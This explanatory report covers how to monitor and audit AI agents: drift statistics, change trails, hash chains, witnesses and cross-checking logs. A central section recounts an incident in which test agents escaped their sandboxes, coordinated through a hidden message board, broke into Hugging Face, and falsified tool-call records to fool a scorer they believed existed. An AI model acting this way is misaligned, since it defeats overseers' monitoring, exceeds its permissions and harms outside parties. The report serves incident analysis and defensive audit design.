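To tell whether an agent is getting worse, the retailer needs to measure its behaviour at different times and record which version each measurement describes. A test result of "97 per cent" is of little use in a log without the versions of the model, harness and instructions, the set of test emails, the settings and the number of runs.

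The number of runs matters because results vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent ten times in each of their experiments, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tested an old and a new version once each could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement, so the paper recommends several runs for each task. The retailer's earlier test found a note on the reason for the refund in 970 of 1,000 cases. If the next model version writes the note in 960 cases, ordinary variation could explain the difference, but a fall to 930 would need another explanation.

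An evaluation record that gives only an average also leaves out how consistent the agent is. One of the coding agents solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. A refund agent with a similar pattern would give customers different decisions in identical cases.

Tests use emails that somebody chose in advance, so the retailer should also watch what the agent does with real ones. A drift statistic compares the agent's recent behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier period. The population stability index, which banks use to check whether their loan applicants have changed, works for any set of categories. For each category, it subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share. The index is the sum of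 the results.

Imagine that the retailer's agent also maintains customer records, so that its tool calls read, write or delete data:

| Type of call | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 90% | 80% | −0.10 | −0.118 | 0.012 |
| Write | 9% | 15% | +0.06 | 0.511 | 0.031 |
| Delete | 1% | 5% | +0.04 | 1.609 | 0.064 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.107 |

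A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. By that rule, a value of 0.107 warrants little attention, even though the agent now deletes data five times as often. The rule comes from credit scoring, where no single category is much more dangerous than the others. A retailer using an agent would do better to set a separate alarm for deletions.

Rare actions have even less effect on the index. A tenfold rise in deletions, from 1 in 10,000 calls to 1 in 1,000, would add only about 0.002. If a category had no calls in one period, the formula would have no finite result, so analysts usually merge small categories or replace the zero with a small number. The index also does not depend on the number of calls. It is 0.107 for 200 calls or 200,000, although the larger sample is far stronger evidence of a change.

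More importantly, the index covers only the categories somebody defined. An agent that starts deleting the wrong customers' records at the usual rate has an index of zero. So does one that makes the same calls in a different sequence, such as paying before looking up the order. The refunds to customers who mention lawyers would raise the share of write calls slightly, but probably not enough to notice among thousands of ordinary cases. A high index doesn't identify a cause either. The agent may have changed, or a bad batch of grinders may have led to more refunds.

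### Changes over the life cycle

To look for the cause, the retailer needs a dated list of everything that changed. Developers already keep parts of this list in code repositories, training records and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues argue that the approvals are often missing from the technical records, and propose a single trail for both. It would cover a system from the choice of a model through data use, fine-tuning, evaluation and deployment to monitoring and incident response. Applied to the refund agent, the main entries would look like this:

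| Change | What the trail should hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model | Base model, training data version, settings, resulting version and permission to use the data | The provider trains the model on 40,000 past emails |
| Edited instructions | Old and new text, author and time | "Ask for a photo" becomes "ask for a photo if in doubt" |
| New tool or permission | Tool description, access rights and who granted them | The agent can now issue vouchers |
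| Evaluation | Version tested, test set, results and known limits | 970 of 1,000 notes present |
| Release | Who approved it, for which uses and on what conditions | One shop only for the first month |
| Waiver | The rule set aside, the reason and an end date | No second reviewer during the Christmas rush |
| Incident or rollback | When staff noticed it, what they decided and which version they restored | Return to the previous instructions |

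Approvals and waivers need their own log entries because no component records them automatically. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library that lets managers enter these decisions through a form, while training and serving software add technical events to the same file. The form has fields for the person responsible, the reason, the versions concerned and any conditions. An auditor can then check whether the approval came before the release and covered the version that customers used.

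The proposed entries share a short set of standard fields, including identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. The versions of the instructions and tools have no standard field, so they go into a free-form field for details. For a retailer that rents its model, the instructions and tools probably change most often. Ojewale and colleagues allow for profiles that add required fields for a particular sector or level of risk. A profile for agents could require every release entry to include the versions of the instructions, tools and memory. It could also require approval before any release, which they give as an example for high-risk systems.

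An AI supplier's changes don't appear in the retailer's trail unless the supplier reports them, and suppliers may not want to share their internal records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that suppliers publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, along with the model version and a few other harmless details. The retailer could then link its own release to the supplier's update without seeing the training data. So far, the researchers have shown only that the software works, and they leave to future studies how auditors and regulators would use such a trail.

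Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete trail doesn't identify the cause of a problem. If refunds jump on 14 September, the retailer might find that someone edited the instructions on 11 September, that the agent got a new tool on the 12th and that the AI company updated the model on the 13th. The retailer can test the first two changes by rerunning the saved emails with the old instructions and then without the new tool. To test the model update, it needs the old model, which the AI company may have withdrawn.

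## Have logs been enough to reconstruct what agents did?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems were recording the agents' work, but OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Investigators later reconstructed most of what the agents did, often to within a minute, and much of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The outside investigators needed more than a thousand internal transcripts before their account was nearly complete.

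Logs can fail an investigator in three ways, and all three happened in this case. The event may never have been recorded, the record may exist but be inaccessible, or the investigator may have the record but not understand it.

### What happened, and who held which records

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a given flaw. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They also used the server to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

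Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had by then worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. OpenAI identified the model as one of its own on 20 July and announced this the next day.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from removals noted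 in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

| Record | Where it was | What it gave investigators | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity logs | A code sandbox that the agents had used | About 17,600 actions | The name of the model |
| Message board | OpenAI's package server | Over 70,000 messages and files | Some messages went through other channels |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | Reasoning and tool calls from about 1,300 runs | No times for individual actions; some stretches missing |
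| Security alerts | OpenAI | Warnings on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | None pointed to Hugging Face |
| Stolen credentials and server names | Both companies | The match that linked the two investigations | Useful only once the companies compared them |

### How solid are the published figures?

The figure of 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* run from 3,779 on 9 July to 1,130 on 13 July and add up to 17,613, the total that Dubach also gives. The figure is a minimum because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to a company explanation that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It also includes preparation, since 4,914 of the actions, more than a quarter, took place on 9 and 10 July,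 before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 are those that used the message board. OpenAI found their transcripts by searching for the board's address, which produced 1,196 matches. Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the transcripts, and it classified about 700 of these agents as having taken part in the attack. Hugging Face's timeline attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent". Hundreds of agents apparently looked like one to the company, as happens when actions arrive without an identifier for the agent behind them.

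Counting the messages was harder because agents had split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' naming convention. In their main text, the investigators report about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items they couldn't classify. Their table of categories adds up to 75,449 messages and files for 7 to 13 July. "Over 70,000" fairly describes both totals, but the exact number depends on how one sorts the fragments.

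OpenAI's table of events and the reconstruction by outside investigators Wijk and colleagues also agree on most dates. Their times are within about ten minutes of each other for when agents found Hugging Face credentials (10 July, 09:41 UTC), first extracted data from one of its servers (11 July, 04:38) and first ran a command there (11 July, 16:07). But OpenAI counts 14 credentials found on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

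A larger disagreement concerns the first message on the board. OpenAI puts it at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00, seven hours after the same agent discovered that it could create entries on the server, so the 16:01 entry was probably a test. Tests and messages look alike in the server's records, and only the agent's reasoning shows which entry was meant for a reader.

The two companies' timelines also differ. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running a command with administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of that kind to 11:34 that day. If both companies are describing the same machine, either one timeline is wrong by more than seven hours or the agents' earlier command left no record that OpenAI could find.

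### Events that left no record, or a false one

To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93. Six more messages clearly or probably came from an agent in their set, but the action was missing, and they could not trace the last message. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

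Resets erased much of the missing part. When a sandbox was reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and the most recent part of its transcript disappeared, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Other transcripts stopped early. In one case, a script that an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

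Harness developers can avoid the first problem by storing logs where a reset doesn't affect them. If the retailer's refund agent crashed and restarted from a saved state, a log stored with that state would be missing the same minutes as the agent's memory, possibly including a payment.

False entries are worse than missing ones. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had tampered with tool calls so that the recorded result was not the real one. In some cases, the command that ran was different from the one in the transcript. The agents did this because they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out that they missed better forgeries.

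OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the manipulation attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts they were given. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate record, but neither report explains this. An investigator would want to know which copy is reliable and how an outsider could verify that it is unaltered.

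The message board record may also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights on the server and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful attempt. However, they had no transcripts from the final days, when deleting messages would have been easiest.

### Records that existed but were out of reach

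For more than two weeks, the outside investigators worked with a minority of the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 80 and then another 200, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators tested this set by trying to trace a sample of messages to their authors. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

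OpenAI then supplied the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. The investigators discovered only from these that agents had successfully falsified tool calls, which an earlier search for deception in the smaller set had missed. Selecting transcripts by known signs of an attack tends to leave out whatever nobody has thought of yet, so it was better to search simply for every transcript that mentioned the board.

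The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between, they assumed it took a step every 30 seconds.

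They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test worked only where other known times were close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check, so some record of them existed. None of this would have been necessary if each entry had a timestamp, which ISO/IEC's 2025 draft recommends but does not require in its clause on the design of logging.

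Earlier messages were missing too. OpenAI replaced its package server on 6 July after agents had compromised it, and told the investigators that this erased the messages on the old board. But OpenAI's own report says that staff preserved the old server's storage, and that messages on it date back to 12 May. OpenAI may have removed the messages from the agents' board but kept a copy. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so what is known about the agents' earlier habits comes almost entirely from OpenAI's account.

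### Warnings that people saw and misjudged

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates come from its own report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
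| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had brought down the package server, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights | OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere | The companies compared records and found the connection |

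The warning of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders had worked out that agents were using a package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they didn't treat this as a reason to end the test. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

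In the final step, OpenAI told Hugging Face which credentials it had found, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had held half of the evidence for days. A shared identifier, such as the trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for cooperating agents, would have linked the halves sooner, but agents breaking into a system can't be expected to pass one on.

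OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool calls. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tuned the system knowing what to look for, and nobody outside has tested the claim. The pause rule may matter more than the faster alert, because in June an alert arrived in time and people decided to carry on.

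The delay was longer in a case involving an Australian Medicare portal. The access happened in June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government heard about it in September. These dates alone don't show whether a record was missing in June or existed but nobody read it, though the effect is the same for the people whose data such a portal holds.

### Transcripts too long for people to read

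Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 65,000 hours. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Hugging Face also says it analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

The investigators' agents ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The agents rated what they found from 1 to 5 and wrote summaries, and the investigators checked selected passages by hand. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and for several searches the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it.

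The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title. One analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

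GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. A second reading by a different model would have been at least a partial check.

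People can disagree about why the agents acted. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was relying on a record of actions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and found that agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

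OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning text, and reported that the agents tried to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their version explains more of the evidence, because many agents had already worked out the answers and were looking for a way to make them appear legitimate. Neither version is certain, because reasoning text can leave out what influenced a decision.

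Controlled studies had already shown that the decisive error in an agent's log is hard to find. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake, and the researchers asked language models to identify both. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

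*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of locating and classifying all the errors in 148 human-annotated logs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the percentages are out of date. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 suggest that the difficulty remains, at least for very long transcripts. However, models in the studies had to find one faulty step or list errors, whereas the investigators wanted an account of what hundreds of agents did and why.

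### Did investigators have the information they needed?

Ezell and colleagues distinguish three sources of failure: the system, such as how the model was trained; the context, such as a misleading instruction or a broken tool; and cognitive errors by the agent, such as misunderstanding its task. They also list the information investigators need to tell these apart. The July case supports that list, because no single item on it would have been enough.

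| Information | What the outside investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Reasoning and tool calls for most of the agents on the board | Activity lost to resets, exact times, most of the period before 7 July |
| System documentation | The agents' tasks and instructions; answers from nine OpenAI researchers | A full public account of how the main model was trained |
| System access | GPT-5.6 Sol | The model that ran about 95 per cent of the attacking agents |
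| Information about tools | How the package server and the scorer worked | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

The transcripts alone would have shown agents claiming that their tasks were impossible, but a reader would have needed to know about the test to see that the agents were often right. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and many of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

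Investigators also had to combine two sources to see the agents' largest cognitive error. The agents wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had worked out within hours. The effort would have been hard to explain from the list of actions alone, and an investigator who saw only the reasoning might have believed that the scorer existed.

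The evidence is weakest on the system itself. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, an internal research model, after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun it in the same situation to see how often it would join the attack, or whether it would join without encouragement from other agents. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings had become more frequent during one run, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. This is a likely cause, but the independent investigation didn't cover training.

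According to The Decoder, METR's wider proposal for such investigations includes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. The investigators have also not established why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was.

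Hugging Face had far less information. It could reconstruct thousands of actions, but it had no access to the agents' instructions, their reasoning or the model. If OpenAI had not found the stolen credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

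## How can an outsider tell that a log is unaltered and complete?

The investigators of the July attack could estimate how complete OpenAI's transcripts were only because the agents had also left messages on a separate server. Similarly, an auditor who receives the refund agent's log from the retailer needs to know whether anyone has changed it since the harness wrote it (its integrity) and whether it contains every event it should (its completeness). The auditor can mostly verify integrity with little effort using cryptography, but needs a record that somebody else wrote to check completeness.

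### Who could change the log

The retailer may want to hide an unapproved refund before an audit, and an intruder who takes over the server may want to remove traces of the break-in. The agent can also change the log if one of its tools can write to the folder where the harness keeps it. In the July case, agents falsified the recorded results of their own tool calls.

Most current agent software gives outsiders little way to verify its logs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses) and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the running software. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the same software wrote. A language model read the source code and quoted the lines behind each verdict. A second model from another company also found no such record in any framework, but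 no person checked these particular verdicts.

The first step is to move the recorder out of the agent's reach. The harness sends each entry to a separate program on another machine, under an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The private key should also be kept on the recorder's machine, because an agent that could read it could sign forged entries that would pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' permissions, keeps all keys and rules away from the software that runs the agent for this reason. The first version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), also separates the log store from the agent. An agent's own records can be useful, but a third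 party needs evidence that the agent's side can't later deny.

A separate recorder protects the log from the agent and makes an intruder's work harder, but it doesn't protect the log from the retailer, whose administrators control both machines.

### A hash chain with four entries

Any change to a text produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

`h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))`

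Here r(i) is the content of entry i, h(i) is its hash, H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose a fault in the harness lets a 248-euro refund go out without the required approval, and the harness logs four entries. An administrator later rewrites entry 2 to name an approver. The hashes in the table are invented and only four characters long, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

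| i | Entry | Original hash | Hash after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of 248 euros proposed | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | Original: "allowed, no approval". Rewritten: "approved by clerk 7" | b27c | 61d0 |
| 3 | Request sent to the payment service | 09e3 | e4a7 |
| 4 | Paid, confirmation R-90412 | d85b | 2c96 |

If the administrator changes only the text of entry 2, anyone with the log can detect the change. Recomputing the hash from 4f1a and the new text gives 61d0, but the log still contains b27c. A more careful administrator would replace b27c with 61d0 and then recompute the hashes of entries 3 and 4, which takes a fraction of a second. The rebuilt chain is consistent, so an auditor who receives only that chain can't distinguish it from an unaltered one.

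The auditor can detect the rewrite if someone outside the retailer's control has kept the last hash of the original chain, d85b. The rebuilt chain ends in 2c96, and the administrator has no practical way to find a false entry 2 that would make it end in d85b.

### What a witness adds

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source program by Brian Kuan that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals into a hash chain. Customers can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. But a vendor could delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain, and the file would still be consistent. To guard against this, an outside party, called a witness, needs to store the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals.

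The count matters because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out in describing a biosecurity screening system for AI agents. If the administrator deleted entries 3 and 4, the other two would still pass every internal check. A witness that had stored "four entries, d85b" could show that two were missing.

Outsiders have no reason to trust a witness that the retailer runs itself. Kuan plans to fund halo-record with a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in recommending outside witnesses, but the argument for them is valid whichever outsider runs them.

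An administrator can still alter entries made since the last check. Suppose the witness stores the count and hash at 09:00 and 10:00, and the faulty refund goes out at 09:14. Until 10:00, the administrator can rewrite or remove the refund's entries, rebuild the chain from that point and give the witness the hash of the false version, which the witness's record will then match. An edit at 10:05 would be detectable because the log would no longer match the hash stored at 10:00. More frequent checks reduce the time available for undetected changes but don't eliminate it.

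The retailer could also keep two versions of the log and show each witness a different one. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, addresses this by having each witness sign a statement that it has checked the log's latest state for consistency. A reader can then require several witnesses' signatures on the same state.

### Checking one entry without the others

To check entry 2 against a hash that the witness stored much later, an auditor has to recompute every hash in between. For a year of refunds, this is slow and would mean handing over thousands of customers' records. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. For four entries:

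`A = H(r1), B = H(r2), C = H(r3), D = H(r4)`

`root = H(H(A, B), H(C, D))`

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the retailer gives the auditor the entry and the hashes A and H(C, D). This is called an inclusion proof. The auditor computes B from the entry, combines it with A, combines the result with H(C, D) and checks the final hash against the root that the witness holds. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, and 20 SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes.

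Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree of this kind on 80 million events. Their program needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was in the log, while a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The same tree can prove that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. A witness that asks for this proof at every check can reject a rewritten history without reading the entries.

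A log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it without risk. An inclusion proof also covers only one entry, so it can't show that no others are missing.

### Protecting old entries after a break-in

An intruder who takes over the recorder at 14:00 also gets its key. If it is an ordinary key, the intruder can rewrite the morning's entries and seal them again. In 1997, Bellare and Yee proposed a property called forward integrity, which requires that an intruder be unable to forge entries from before the break-in.

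The recorder protects earlier entries from an intruder by changing its secret key. It uses the current key to compute a code for each entry or group of entries. At the end of each period, it replaces the key with a hash of the key, `K(t+1) = H(K(t))`, and deletes the old one. *Even More Practical Secure Logging* describes this way of replacing the key. An intruder who gets the 14:00 key can't run the hash function backwards to get the 13:45 key, so any change to earlier entries leaves a code that doesn't match. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presents a method that takes little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

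Linux's systemd logging service includes a version of this, called Forward Secure Sealing. Ghaf uses it, and its documentation, *Forward Secure Sealing*, gives a default of 15 minutes between seals. An intruder can still delete the whole log, so Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* recommends forwarding copies to another machine. It also warns that tampering is detected only at the next verification.

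Forward integrity gives little protection against the retailer. Anyone with an early key can compute all the later ones, so a retailer that kept a copy of the first key could forge the entire log. The key for checking a systemd log must also stay secret, according to a mailing-list reply in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*. An auditor can check public-key signatures without holding any secret.

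### A valid chain can contain false entries

All these methods protect an entry only after the recorder has received it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and making the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly passed the check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

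Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

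An outsider can't reliably detect alterations by reading a log carefully. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked models and people which records had been changed. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

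### What an auditor can conclude from a log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no better method of reading the log could solve the problem. The paper considers claims such as "a person approves every external email". Before an auditor can check a claim, someone must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

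The retailer might claim that a clerk approved every refund above 200 euros in September before the payment went out. The proofs assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but doesn't invent any, and that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them.

Suppose an agent's log for September shows 30 large refunds, all with approval. The agent may have made only those 30, or it may have made one more without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which happened. Either "supported" or "contradicted" could therefore be wrong as a verdict on the claim that every large refund had approval, and the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

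Three conditions for supporting a claim follow from this argument:

- **Coverage.** The auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as the log of a gateway that every refund has to pass through. Without it, the second September is always possible.
- **Authorisation.** The evidence must show that a person approved the action with the details that matter, such as the amount and the recipient. If only the agent's side records approvals, the same log could exist in a September when nobody approved anything.
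- **Completeness as well as integrity.** The missing refund changes neither the signed entries nor the hash that the witness holds. Both Septembers pass every signature and chain check, so these checks can't support the claim.

Contradicting a claim is much easier. One refund above the limit is enough if the complete record of approvals contains none that covers it.

In the paper's invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues after a signed-in person approves it. The grant names the recipient and contains a hash of the attachment. A mail gateway independently records each delivery.

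| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| The agent's log, the grant and the gateway agree on one email | This email followed the policy | Three separate writers recorded matching details |
| The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the complete grant log has no grant | The claim is contradicted | A confirmation is not a grant |
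| The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The grant may have existed |
| A valid signed log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have used the agent's account |

The difference between a confirmation and a grant would matter to the retailer too. When a clerk confirms a refund by clicking "OK" in the agent's own window, the harness writes "approved by clerk 7", but a faulty harness could write the same line when nobody had clicked. Another team's server could instead issue a grant recording that clerk 7 approved a refund of 248 euros to the original card for order 88431. If the harness then requested 284 euros, the grant would not cover the payment. A clerk could still approve 20 refunds at once if the grant listed each one. Neither record would show whether the clerk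 understood what they were approving.

The proofs are short and follow almost directly from the assumption that the audited party can leave things out. In practice, they help an auditor decide which extra record to ask for, though the researchers haven't tested their method on real audits. The assumption that agents don't invent actions is less safe, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness do so. If agents can invent actions, an unapproved refund that appears only in the agent's own log no longer proves a violation, but the three conditions still apply.

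### Comparing the log with other people's records

For refunds, the payment service already keeps a second record. The auditor can use confirmation numbers to check that every refund in the agent's log appears in the service's ledger, and vice versa.

| Result | Possible explanations | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund appears only in the ledger | The log lost the entry, the agent paid by an unlogged route, or a clerk used the same account | The payment service's record of which program sent the request |
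| The refund appears only in the log | The payment failed, or the harness recorded one that never happened | The customer's bank statement |
| The amounts differ | Someone altered the log, or the harness changed the amount | The request as the payment service received it |

The ledger covers only what passes through the payment service. If the agent can also issue vouchers, the auditor needs an independent record of those. The ledger doesn't record who approved a refund, so the auditor still needs the grants.

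Where an action leaves no outside record, the operator can add a second recorder that the harness doesn't control. Dai and colleagues recorded the harness's traffic with the model, as well as the programs it started and the files it changed, because a harness can't avoid either point. They then looked for anything that appeared in only this record or only the harness's log. Using rules fixed beforehand, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers then added exemptions, some after reading those records, which reduced the false alarms to one.

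Recording the model's traffic isn't enough if the harness also sends false results to the model. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of failed software tests to "passed" before either the model or the log received it. The second recorder's copy of the traffic contained the same false output. But the recorder had separately saved the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

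An operator that runs the second recorder could rewrite that record too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model supplier's own copies of 708 model calls, and all matched exactly. The retailer could do the same if its supplier keeps such copies, though they would contain the agent's refund requests but not the payments. The experiments covered five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the comparison works on an agent that runs for days. An operator can also plant test events and check whether they reach the log.

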